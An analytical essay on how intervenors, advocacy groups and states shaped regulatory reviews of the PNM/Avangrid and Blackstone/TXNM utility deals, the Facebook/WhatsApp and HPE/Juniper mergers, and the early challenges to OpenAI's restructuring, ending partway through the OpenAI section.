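The state supreme court's decision lists twelve intervenors, including the attorney general, an electrical workers' union, a county, a water authority, several Navajo and community groups, and environmental organisations such as Western Resource Advocates.

During 2021 the companies negotiated with the intervenors and wrote the results into a stipulation, a settlement that parties ask the commission to adopt. The companies kept adding promises, including reliability standards with penalties for missing them, and most intervenors eventually supported the settlement. By December the supporters included the attorney general and several unions, environmental groups and businesses (S&P Global, 2021).

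Environmental groups had a reason to want Avangrid as the buyer. The companies argued that Avangrid's better credit ratings would help PNM move away from fossil fuels faster, since a utility that borrows cheaply can build wind and solar plants at lower cost. Iberdrola's size would also give PNM more purchasing power.

New Energy Economy, a small environmental nonprofit in Santa Fe, would not sign the settlement. Its director, Mariel Nanasi, saw the merger as a choice between New Mexico's existing energy model and something new. Asked about PNM's executives, she said "I do hate them", according to New Mexico News Port's *PNM’s biggest watch dog is out to stop its merger*. In 2014 the group had been one of several parties that contested PNM's settlement over a coal plant, and the hearing examiner in that case also advised the commission to reject the agreement.

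### What New Energy Economy got into evidence

The companies' incomplete answer to one of New Energy Economy's written questions, numbered 4-55, caused them lasting trouble. On 11 May 2021 the hearing examiner, Ashley Schannauer, ordered them to respond, and he concluded that their reply a week later was also incomplete. On 14 June he demanded information about possible violations of the discovery rules. He warned in his orders that the companies could face sanctions.

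That same month, Spanish authorities put Iberdrola's chairman and chief executive, Ignacio Galán, under criminal investigation in a corporate espionage case that included allegations of bribery and falsifying documents. Iberdrola notified the commission, but New Energy Economy asked for more, and the examiner then opened his own inquiry, according to Utility Dive. The supporters could fairly object to giving the investigation much weight, since an investigation is not a finding of guilt.

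The third subject was service. Avangrid's utilities had faced more than $60 million in penalties and disallowances (costs that a regulator will not let a utility collect from customers). New Energy Economy and the commission's own staff both raised concerns about service. The staff had questioned whether a global conglomerate could serve PNM's customers reliably and cheaply, citing recent audits of Avangrid's utilities on the East Coast.

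| Evidence | How it reached the commission | What came of it | Likely to have come up without New Energy Economy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangrid's service record | Commission staff and opponents | The examiner's and the chairman's main objection | Yes |
| The Spanish investigation | Iberdrola's notice, then an inquiry that the group requested | Commissioners cited it | Yes, but perhaps without the inquiry |
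| Incomplete discovery answers | The group's question 4-55 | A $10,000 penalty, which a court later vacated | No |

### The examiner's report and the vote

In early September 2021 the deal seemed headed for approval, according to Utility Dive. On 1 November Schannauer advised the commission to reject it. His 445-page report found that "the potential harms outweigh the promised benefits", New Mexico Political Report noted. He thought the companies might have overestimated those benefits, which would mean little anyway to customers without reliable power.

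The companies replied in PNM's *Joint Applicants' Exceptions to the Certification of Stipulation* (2021) that they strongly disagreed about the potential harms. They also asked for oral argument to address the commissioners' concerns. On 8 December the commission refused that request 4 to 1 and then rejected the settlement 5 to 0, according to PNM Resources (2021).

The chairman, Stephen Fischmann, said the case came down to "promises versus actual performance" and pointed to the $60 million. Earlier that month he had called the deal "fool's gold". Bloomberg Law's *Avangrid’s $4.3 Billion PNM Deal Denied by Regulators* (2021) reports that a majority of the commissioners had by then voiced opposition, citing Avangrid's service record and ethical issues, including the Spanish investigation.

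These reasons closely match New Energy Economy's case, but the group had less influence than the match suggests. The examiner stressed reliability most, and the staff's doubts about it came from public audits. The unanimous vote also makes it less likely that any one group was decisive. The group most clearly affected the evidence about the companies' candour, since its question led to the discovery dispute and its request led to the Spanish inquiry.

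The group probably had the most influence by refusing to settle. If it had signed, the examiner would have had a settlement backed by the attorney general and far less evidence against the deal. He might still have recommended rejection because of the staff's concerns, but the deal would have had a much better chance of approval.

### An appeal that outlasted the contract

The companies appealed to the New Mexico Supreme Court and extended their merger agreement. They also had reason to hope for a friendlier regulator, because three appointed commissioners were due to replace the five elected ones in 2023. Wells Fargo analysts had suggested in December 2021 that the companies might wait for that change.

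In May 2023 the court refused to send the case back to the new commission. Wells Fargo's analysts then warned that approval might not come until 2025, according to S&P Global. The court heard arguments that September but had not ruled when Avangrid ended the deal at the start of January 2024. Avangrid said it was unclear when the court would rule or when the regulators would act afterwards, Fortune (2024) reported.

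At PNM's request, the court then dismissed every issue except the $10,000 discovery penalty. New Energy Economy defended the penalty, but the commission conceded that only Avangrid had broken the rules, and in March 2024 the court held that the other companies should not have to pay. State law does not let the court modify a commission order, so it had to vacate the whole order, including the rejection of the merger. By then the companies were no longer pursuing the merger, and no court ever decided whether the commission was right to reject it.

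### What the refusal cost, and when to settle

On the day of the vote, conservation and community groups complained that New Mexico had lost hundreds of millions of dollars (Western Resource Advocates, *New Mexico PRC Vote to Deny Avangrid/PNM Merger Will Have Damaging Consequences*, 2021). The refusal cancelled every condition the settling groups had won, and PNM lost a prospective parent with a better credit rating and experience building renewable energy. But the benefits were promises from a company whose record was in dispute, so customers could have lost no more than the face value of those promises.

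The two sides differed mainly over how far to trust Avangrid. Suppose a settlement would bring customers $200 million if the buyer ran the utility well, but poor service would cost them a net $600 million if it ran the utility badly. On these made-up figures, settling is the better choice if the chance of bad management is below 25%, the point at which the expected gain and expected loss are both $150 million. Penalties for unreliable service strengthen the case for settling because they compensate customers and give the buyer a reason to perform, while evidence of past failures weakens it.

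An intervenor also has to guess what everyone else will do. A group that expects the commission to approve the merger anyway has good reason to settle, since it may win a condition that it would not get by opposing the merger and losing. But its signature helps the companies argue that the deal serves the public. If every group reasons this way, a bad merger can face almost no opposition, even though none of the groups likes it much.

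A group that holds out against a settlement does not lose the conditions other groups negotiate, because those conditions benefit all customers if the commission approves the settlement. Its opposition may also push the companies to offer the other groups more. But it gives up the chance to write its own conditions, and it risks blocking a deal that would have left customers better off. New Energy Economy's choice was defensible given the evidence about Avangrid's record, though the other groups were not foolish to settle.

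### Blackstone's offer for the same company

PNM Resources renamed itself TXNM Energy and found another buyer. On 19 May 2025 it announced an $11.5 billion sale to Blackstone Infrastructure, part of the world's largest private equity firm. The companies applied to the New Mexico commission for approval that August. They offered $175 million in benefits, including $105 million in credits on customers' bills, according to Grant County Beat. The credits come to about $200 per customer, which the company called the largest such credit in the state's history.

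In Texas, the commission's staff, the state's consumer office, several cities and the large customers' groups all settled in December 2025, and the regulator cancelled its hearings (TXNM Energy's *Parties in Texas Reach Unanimous Settlement for Approval of Blackstone Infrastructure Acquisition*). In New Mexico, New Energy Economy intervened again, as did the Center for Biological Diversity, the Coalition for Clean Affordable Energy, the New Mexico Consumer Protection Alliance and a nonprofit called Prosperity Works. The attorney general's office, now called the New Mexico Department of Justice, had supported Avangrid but was among the critics this time.

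Prosperity Works found a legal weakness in the deal, a share purchase made without the commission's approval. In June 2025, weeks after the announcement, a Blackstone affiliate had paid $400 million for 8 million new TXNM shares. State law requires approval before anyone acting in concert with a utility company buys its stock "for the purposes of" an acquisition, and makes unapproved purchases void. On 6 February 2026 Prosperity Works asked the commission's hearing examiners to make the companies show why the purchase was lawful. The Department of Justice joined the motion within two weeks, and New Energy Economy, the Coalition for Clean Affordable Energy and the commission's staff also supported it.

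The companies replied that the share sale was ordinary financing and gave Blackstone no control over TXNM. They argued that the law should apply only to controlling stakes, with 10% as the benchmark. Otherwise, they said, buying a single share might require approval, and investors would avoid New Mexico's utilities. Their opponents answered that the provision does not mention control, although another part of the same section does. They also noted that legislators had removed a 10% threshold from the original bill.

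The examiners paused the merger case, held a one-day hearing and sided with the opponents on 8 June (Barrett and Schaefer, *Recommended Decision for Show Cause Proceeding*, 2026). On 2 July the commission ordered the companies to reverse the sale and fined them $300,000 (Montaño, *Regulators order $400M stock sale reversed and PNM/Blackstone to pay $300k*, 2026). The fine was the legal maximum, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Regulators Order Blackstone, TXNM to Reverse Illegal Stock Transaction* (2026), but less than a tenth of 1% of the $400 million sale. The delay probably hurt the companies more, because the examiners had called off the main hearing, due in August, and the companies had to extend their agreement to May 2027.

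The evidence that Prosperity Works caused this order is stronger than the evidence that New Energy Economy caused the 2021 rejection. Prosperity Works filed its motion first and named a specific transaction and statute, and the examiners granted the motion within five weeks. The staff or the Department of Justice might have raised the purchase later, but neither had done so in the eight months between the purchase and the motion, and the examiners' account of the dispute begins with Prosperity Works.

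The order did not mean that the commission opposed private equity. On 30 July it voted 2 to 1 to approve the $1.25 billion sale of New Mexico Gas Company to another private equity firm, Bernhard Capital Partners, despite the attorney general's concerns (Horwath (2026), in *State regulators approve New Mexico Gas Co. sale to private equity firm*). The conditions included a freeze on base rates until early 2028, according to KSFR's *New Mexico utility regulators approve NM Gas Co sale to private equity* (2026). Blackstone's bid also has local support, and union officials argued against its opponents at a public hearing in Albuquerque that same week.

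By mid-September, TXNM had undone the share sale with $400 million of borrowed money. The New Mexico Department of Justice was by then asking about indirect costs to customers (Wilden (2026), in *Blackstone-TXNM deal faces fresh questions from New Mexico DOJ*). The examiners had suggested that the companies withdraw their application and start again. Instead, on 15 September the companies asked the commission to accept an improved offer, worth more than $300 million and including a board run by New Mexicans (Davis (2026), in *Blackstone to offer $300 million in incentives, more transparency in new bid*). The increase of at least $125 million came two and a half months after the order, so the intervenors who forced the delay can probably claim some credit. Customers will get the money only if the commission approves the acquisition, and it had not yet held its main hearing when the companies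 made the new offer.

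## Two technology mergers: Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and HPE's purchase of Juniper

In a federal merger review, outsiders have far fewer rights than New Mexico's intervenors had. They can complain to the antitrust agencies, and if the Justice Department sues to stop a deal and then settles, they can comment before a judge approves the settlement. Two privacy groups filed a complaint when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014. In 2025, state officials, former government lawyers and several nonprofits filed comments opposing a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) buy Juniper Networks.

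### The complaint about WhatsApp

WhatsApp, a messaging service with hundreds of millions of users, carried no advertising and promised to collect very little information about them. Facebook, which made most of its money from targeted advertising, agreed in February 2014 to buy it for $19 billion. On 6 March the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a small legal nonprofit in Washington, and the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a consumer privacy group, filed a complaint with the FTC.

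The groups relied on the FTC's separate power over unfair or deceptive business practices, rather than arguing that the merger would reduce competition. They said that people had chosen WhatsApp because it promised not to use their data for advertising, and that Facebook, which already used such data, intended to do the same with WhatsApp's. They argued that the promise was deceptive because WhatsApp had never adequately told its users that it could be reversed.

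EPIC's *Supplemental Materials in Support of Pending Complaint* (2014) quotes the groups' requests to the FTC. The groups wanted the agency to investigate Facebook's access to WhatsApp's phone numbers and metadata (records such as who messaged whom, and when) and to halt the purchase until it had dealt with the problem. If the purchase went ahead, they wanted an order keeping WhatsApp users' information away from Facebook's data collection.

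Eleven days after the complaint, founder Jan Koum wrote on the company's blog that WhatsApp would stay independent and keep its principles, and he called speculation to the contrary "irresponsible". The groups were not reassured. In *EPIC & CDD file follow-up Whatsapp complaint at FTC*, the Center for Digital Democracy said the founders could not guarantee what Facebook would eventually do, and invited them to sign a voluntary 20-year agreement with the FTC.

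The new evidence in the groups' 21 March supplement was largely press reports and readers' comments on them. Many of the readers distrusted Facebook, a few said they would delete WhatsApp, and one said they had never used it. This was some evidence that users cared about the promise, but it gave the FTC no information about what Facebook planned to do with the data.

### What the FTC's letter was worth

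Adweek's *FTC approves $19B Facebook-WhatsApp deal* reported that the FTC let the purchase proceed on 10 April and sent the companies a warning at the same time. Jessica Rich, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises under its new owner. If it broke them, both companies could be violating the FTC Act, and possibly an order Facebook had accepted in 2011 to settle earlier privacy charges. According to the FTC, the companies needed users' affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data they had already collected. For data they collected in future, Rich only recommended that they let users opt out of any change.

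The deal closed that October. The groups had failed to get the FTC to halt it or order the companies to keep their data separate, and it is uncertain whether their complaint prompted the FTC's letter. The letter came five weeks after the complaint and, like the complaint, treated a broken privacy promise as deception. But the FTC's announcement does not mention the groups. Facebook was already under an FTC order, and the press and European privacy regulators were raising the same concern, so the agency could easily have written the letter without a complaint.

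EPIC may deserve more credit for the older order. EPIC's *In re* (2016) attributes that settlement to a complaint the group filed with other privacy organisations in 2009 and added to in 2010. The letter created no new duties, so its threat depended on the FTC Act and the order. If EPIC is right, its work on an earlier dispute gave the FTC much of its leverage over the merger.

The letter was tested in August 2016, when WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some other account data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the advertising use. They had to accept the new terms, which the company could call consent, but the data-sharing setting was on by default. EPIC and CDD filed a new complaint within days. The FTC brought no public case over the change.

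A warning letter counts as influence if the outside groups caused it and it changes what a company does. WhatsApp waited more than two years before sharing the data. The letter may have contributed to the delay, but so may Koum's public promises and the work of combining two companies. When WhatsApp changed its policy, the FTC did not enforce its warning. At most, the groups won a delay and a clear statement of the rules to cite in their next complaint.

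The FTC later tried to undo the purchase. In December 2020 it sued Facebook for protecting a monopoly by buying rivals, including Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2021 and the FTC filed a new one that summer, according to EPIC's *In re*, the group's running record of the dispute. In November 2025 the judge ruled for the company, by then called Meta. He found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given its competition with TikTok and YouTube. EPIC had long urged the FTC to unwind the purchase, but the lawsuit was about competition, which the 2014 complaint had barely mentioned.

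### Why merger reviews are confidential, and whose evidence counts

The privacy groups quoted strangers on the internet partly because they had no access to better evidence. Federal law keeps companies' merger filings confidential, except in legal proceedings, and for good reasons. Companies hand over price plans, customer lists and board papers that rivals could use against them if the deal collapsed. Confidentiality also protects customers who complain about a supplier they depend on. Without it, the agencies would have to fight for much of the evidence they now get.

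But an outsider cannot correct a company's false statement without knowing about it. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission, which was reviewing the same merger, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal. After WhatsApp's 2016 announcement, the Commission investigated and found that matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and the approval remained in force.

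EPIC and CDD had asked the FTC to look into Facebook's access to phone numbers, which Facebook could use to link Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. This was the right question, but the groups could not see what Facebook was telling the European Commission about it.

Confidentiality also hides an agency's reasons for doing nothing. In February 2014 the FTC ended its review of Google's purchase of Nest, a maker of home thermostats, about three weeks after Google announced the deal. EPIC called this "surprising" and complained that the FTC had failed to address privacy. Outsiders could not tell whether EPIC was right or the staff had considered privacy and found no legal objection.

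Customers and rivals of the merging companies are in a stronger position than advocacy groups. To block a merger, officials must be ready to prove in court that it may substantially reduce competition. A customer can testify that it used one supplier's bid to get a lower price from another, and can produce the bids. A rival knows what it costs to enter the market and how long it takes. An advocacy group seldom has such first-hand evidence. In addition, a harm such as lost privacy fits the legal test only if the companies were competing to offer more privacy.

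Officials still have to take these witnesses' interests into account. If a merger raises prices, rivals can raise theirs too, so a rival has the most reason to object when the merged company would be a tougher competitor. Customers are more credible because higher prices hurt them. But in *United States v. Oracle* (2004), a judge gave little weight to large customers' fears about a software merger because the customers had not supported those fears with evidence of what they would do if prices rose.

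### HPE and Juniper settle days before trial

HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations such as universities and hospitals. They were the second and third largest sellers in the United States, and together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in January 2025. It had strong evidence from HPE's own files, including a sales campaign called "Beat Mist". Mist was Juniper's main wireless product.

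On 27 June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, the department settled. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business that mainly served smaller customers, and to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. The federal judge, Casey Pitts, signed an interim order on 30 June that let the merger close, and it closed on 2 July.

Under the Tunney Act, a judge must approve a settlement like this. In 1971 the Nixon administration settled an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT, which was then accused of offering to help finance the Republican convention in return. Senator John Tunney wanted to open such deals to the public, and Congress passed the act in 1974.

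The Act requires the department to publish a proposed settlement at least 60 days before it takes effect, along with a statement of its likely impact on competition and the alternatives the department considered. The companies must disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except for talks solely between the department and their lawyers in the case. Anyone may comment for 60 days, and the department must publish the comments and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The judge may hear witnesses or admit outsiders to the case, but does not have to.

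These rights exist only when the department asks a court to approve a settlement. The public gets no comment period if an agency simply lets a merger through, as the FTC did with WhatsApp, or if the department drops its lawsuit.

### Who commented, and what changed

The department's notice inviting comments appeared on 10 July, after the merger had already happened. The department received only twelve comments, according to *Declaration of Jeremy M. Goldstein in Support of Response of United States*.

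The comments came mostly from people who knew antitrust law or Washington well. Six members of Congress and 20 attorneys general (State Attorneys General, 2025) filed comments. Former Antitrust Division professionals argued that the settlement would not fix the harm the Justice Department had alleged, and that the companies had not properly disclosed their lobbying. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Files Tunney Act Comments Questioning Unusual HPE/Juniper Settlement* urged the court to gather more evidence before deciding. One commenter said the department should never have sued.

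The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly nonprofit, made some of the most detailed criticisms. It objected that the department had let the merger close before anyone had agreed to buy Instant On, and it proposed written questions for the government and the companies. It also collected press reports that HPE had used lobbyists with ties to the Trump administration to get around the department's antitrust staff. In July, the department had dismissed two senior antitrust officials, Roger Alford and William Rinner, citing insubordination. Alford said in a speech that two other senior officials had "perverted justice" in the case.

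In November 2025 the department told Pitts to disregard concerns about lobbying from "politicians and advocacy groups" because they were outside the scope of his review, according to Koenig (2025), in *DOJ Defends HPE Merger Deal As 'Prudent Compromise'*. But it also revised the settlement and, unusually, published a list matching each change to the comments that prompted it, by page number. The table below contains selected entries from that list, the Department of Justice's *Changes to Proposed Final Judgment in Response to Public Comments*.

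| Change to the settlement | Whose comments the department cited | Did the department call it a standard or typical term? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a limit on the software licensee's recruiting of Juniper staff | States; American Economic Liberties Project | No |
| Lets the licensee get up to six more months of transitional help | States; American Economic Liberties Project | No |
| Defines the licensed software more precisely | Former staff; American Economic Liberties Project | No |
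| Requires a buyer and licensee able to compete in this market | Former staff | Yes |
| Stops HPE from financing the sale or buying the assets back | American Economic Liberties Project | Yes |
| Lets the government seek penalties and its costs if HPE breaks the terms | States; former staff; American Economic Liberties Project | Yes |

Outside groups rarely get such direct evidence of influence. The department cited the American Economic Liberties Project in five of the list's nine entries. The department wanted Pitts to approve the settlement, so it had a reason to look responsive. But several of the requests were specific, and these terms appeared in the settlement only after the comments.

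The changes were also small. HPE still had to sell only Instant On, which had about 0.1% of the market, and only had to license the software rather than sell it. The department usually includes some of the new terms, so the commenters had partly been pointing out omissions.

### What the states found

In October 2025, 12 states and the District of Columbia asked to join the case. Members of Congress and former department officials had also asked Pitts for a full hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *HPE-Juniper Merger to Face Additional Scrutiny, Judge Rules* (2025). On 18 November, he allowed the states to intervene. They had no right to do so, but he had discretion to admit them because their own antitrust claims overlapped with the department's. An advocacy group that neither buys nor sells network equipment would rarely have such a claim.

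The states then had almost three months to collect documents and question witnesses under oath. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what they learned. Pitts noted that the government and the companies did not meaningfully contest the account.

HPE had hired three well-connected advisers in January 2025. One of them, Mike Davis, had at first welcomed the lawsuit, writing online "3 into 2? You must sue." At one stage HPE offered to include promises to invest in America in the settlement. The antitrust staff rejected its offers through May and June and insisted on the sale of a much larger part of Juniper. HPE then bypassed them and went to Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general. Woodward agreed to terms within days. HPE drafted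 the statement on competition that the department is supposed to write for the public. Rinner testified that the department's only significant change was to remove a promise on prices.

Some of the evidence was weaker. Alford testified that Davis had threatened to destroy the career of Gail Slater, the head of the antitrust division, but he was repeating what Slater had told him. The order also mentions that the staff may have advised against suing. If so, the settlement would look less like giving up an obviously strong case.

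The states also showed that the companies and the department had both broken the Tunney Act. The companies had not disclosed their contacts with the CIA, the Defense Department and other security officials, or one adviser's talks with Mizelle and Woodward. The department had told the public that its only alternative to the settlement was a trial, although it had considered at least three other remedies.

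### Why the judge approved it anyway

Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He held that the disclosure failures had done no lasting harm because the states had since uncovered the missing facts. This reasoning is awkward for anyone who investigates a settlement, because he excused the violations partly because the states had exposed them.

He also ruled that he could not reject the settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it. He had to judge its effect on competition, which meant deciding what would happen if he rejected it. He wrote that approving the settlement would clearly be worse for competition than blocking the merger, but he had no power to block it. If he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial or drop the case, and HPE would then keep Juniper without any conditions.

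His doubts about a trial came partly from the market shares. Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

Juniper had about 10.7% of the market and HPE about 16%, so the merger raised the market concentration index by about 342 points. Under their guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and takes the index above 1,800. The government's expert estimated that the index would be 3,874 after this merger. But the combined share of about 27% was below the 30% at which the Supreme Court presumed a merger illegal in 1963, and the increase in the index was much smaller than in the main appeals court case that the states cited.

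Pitts compared the right outcomes, but he did not estimate their chances, and his conclusion depends on them. Suppose the settlement preserved a tenth of the competition that blocking the merger would have preserved. Refusing the settlement would then be better if the department had more than a 10% chance of both going to trial and winning. A 25% chance of going to trial and a 50% chance of winning there would give 12.5%, just above that threshold. The weaker the remedy, the smaller the chance of victory needed to justify a refusal, and Pitts thought this remedy would help only to a "somewhat limited extent". But department leaders who had overruled their staff to settle were not very likely to fight on. I think the decision was defensible, but it was a closer call than the order suggests.

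The states also pointed to bidding data from other businesses as a sign that the software licence was worth little. Pitts declined to count it for or against the settlement, partly because of the bidders' "adversarial position".

Five days later, Vasant (2026) reported in *US states 'disappointed' by HPE-Juniper order as they consider 'options'* that the states said they were disappointed and were considering an appeal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court had acted "under duress" after the administration threatened to drop the case. The order itself mentions only the possibility that the administration would drop it. Legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act was now a dead letter (Daily Journal, *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act*, 2026).

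Judges almost never reject the Justice Department's antitrust settlements. One rejected a settlement with Microsoft in 1995, but an appeals court reversed him. Congress strengthened the Tunney Act in 2004 by requiring judges to weigh a list of factors when reviewing settlements, but it did not stop the department from dropping a case.

### A complaint or a comment?

The FTC did not have to answer EPIC and CDD, and its letter did not make clear whether it had read their complaint. The Justice Department had to publish and answer the comments on HPE, which gave the commenters a few better terms and a record of who had asked for them. A comment is therefore the better tool when it is available, but by the time the department takes comments, it has usually committed to a settlement, and in this case the companies had already merged. A complaint can at least reach officials before they decide.

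The HPE case produced far more information than the WhatsApp complaint did, mostly because the states could question people under oath. Nonprofits could not, although they had asked some of the same questions. For example, the American Economic Liberties Project and two members of Congress suspected that HPE had made a secret side deal with the government, and HPE eventually told the court that there was none. The nonprofits probably helped to show Pitts that the settlement deserved a closer look, but the firings and the press coverage might have been enough on their own.

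Even the states could not continue the Justice Department's lawsuit in its place, but Pitts reminded them that they could still file their own. A few weeks later, states that had sued to block Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery settled in return for a package of concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. Because they had filed their own suit, they could negotiate directly with the companies, and the Justice Department could not end their case by settling its own.

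## OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to October 2025: letters, petitions and a court brief

OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so Attorneys General Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California supervised its charitable assets. Jennings and Bonta, whose office had helped to stop the .org sale, both reviewed the restructuring. Either could have sued to stop it, and OpenAI negotiated with both in private. Outside groups wrote letters, filed a petition and offered a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had already started.

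### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a company such as Google, which answered to shareholders, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out "the private gain of any person".

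Donors gave $130.5 million, but the computing power OpenAI wanted would cost billions. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from opponents of the later plan, lists the safeguards OpenAI adopted. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and every investor signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of returns. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft, a major investor, would have no right to it. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, also included a "stop-and-assist" promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and help it, if that rival came close to building AGI first.

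By 2024 OpenAI wanted a simpler structure. Its latest investors had made their funding conditional on the change, and some could withdraw commitments or reclaim their investment with interest if it did not happen. In late December OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

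A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that balance, and they usually gain most from higher profits. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors ran the whole business, and Jennings and Bonta could act if those directors neglected the mission.

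Objections began before the plan was official. In January 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity, and it wrote to him again later that year as reports of a conversion spread. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to the same reports, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In December Meta, an OpenAI competitor, also urged Bonta to block the plan.

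### Why the judge accepted one brief and refused another

Musk had sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. He then asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen the restructuring until trial. A judge deciding such a request considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, how an order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public interest.

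The *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, discusses the public interest. It is dated 27 December, right after OpenAI's announcement. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Tyler Whitmer, then at a Los Angeles law firm, signed it.

Encode took OpenAI's predictions about AGI at face value and argued that if the technology would transform society, the public had a strong interest in leaving it with a charity whose directors had to put safety first. A PBC's directors would only have to weigh safety against profit. They might also be unable to honour the stop-and-assist promise, since it is hard to see how a company that owes its investors a return could help a competitor. Encode added that the old structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it, a power that OpenAI's chief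 executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned in a 2022 text message. It concluded that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. In a press release, Encode (2024) published supporting statements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also accepted one that Jennings asked to file on 30 December. In it, Jennings told the court that Delaware was investigating the plan, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

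The judge refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's early emails with the founders had created a charitable trust, which was too uncertain to justify such a drastic order. But she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause irreparable harm. She wrote that preventing a breach would be in the public interest if a trust existed, and she offered to try that claim in the autumn. This was close to what Encode wanted her to say. But the brief's effect on her is uncertain, because Musk had argued the point too, and she based her view of the public interest on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and did not mention Encode when she explained it.

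Twelve former OpenAI employees had less success when they asked to file a brief in Elon Musk’s lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their request on 11 April. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it, and described meetings, memos and promises. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, refused the brief on 1 May because it contained factual assertions and did "not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues".

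The employees' brief offered more evidence of what Altman had told his staff, which could not help the judge at this stage of the case. She had already ruled on the injunction and was now deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims. On such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then give him a remedy. Encode's brief contained little that a witness would have to prove. In it, Encode addressed an issue the judge had to decide and spoke for the public, whom neither Musk nor OpenAI represented.

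### Two requests that did not quite agree

In April 2025 two sets of opponents wrote to the attorneys general eight days apart. The first, a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour leaders, sent Bonta a 29-page petition on 9 April. Its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) takes the health insurance conversions of the 1990s as its model. The signatories included the heads of the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and the Asian Law Caucus.

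OpenAI had moved its staff and technology into the subsidiary in 2019, and the petitioners thought that charitable trust law allowed this only because the nonprofit kept control. They argued that the nonprofit's control had since failed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but people with a financial interest in the company got him reinstated, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. The December plan would also remove the nonprofit's formal control.

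The petitioners also argued that OpenAI was breaking federal tax law, which forbids a charity to operate for private benefit. They cited press reports that, under the terms of Microsoft's investment, the nonprofit would receive only 2% of profits until Microsoft's share reached a cap of $92 billion. They wanted Bonta to sue, halt the restructuring and transfer the charitable assets to independent nonprofits. They said any valuation should include the right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February.

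The second request was the Not For Private Gain letter, sent to both attorneys general on 17 April. Its drafters were Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Whitmer, by then at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit. Three Nobel laureates and nine other former OpenAI employees signed it.

Not For Private Gain argued that the price paid for the nonprofit's control did not matter, because no sum would buy it as much influence over AGI as it already had. The signatories said that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure that AGI went well, and that building it was only one means to that end. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision, a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and may not take an action that clearly threatens them. The signatories compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling control of the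 Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

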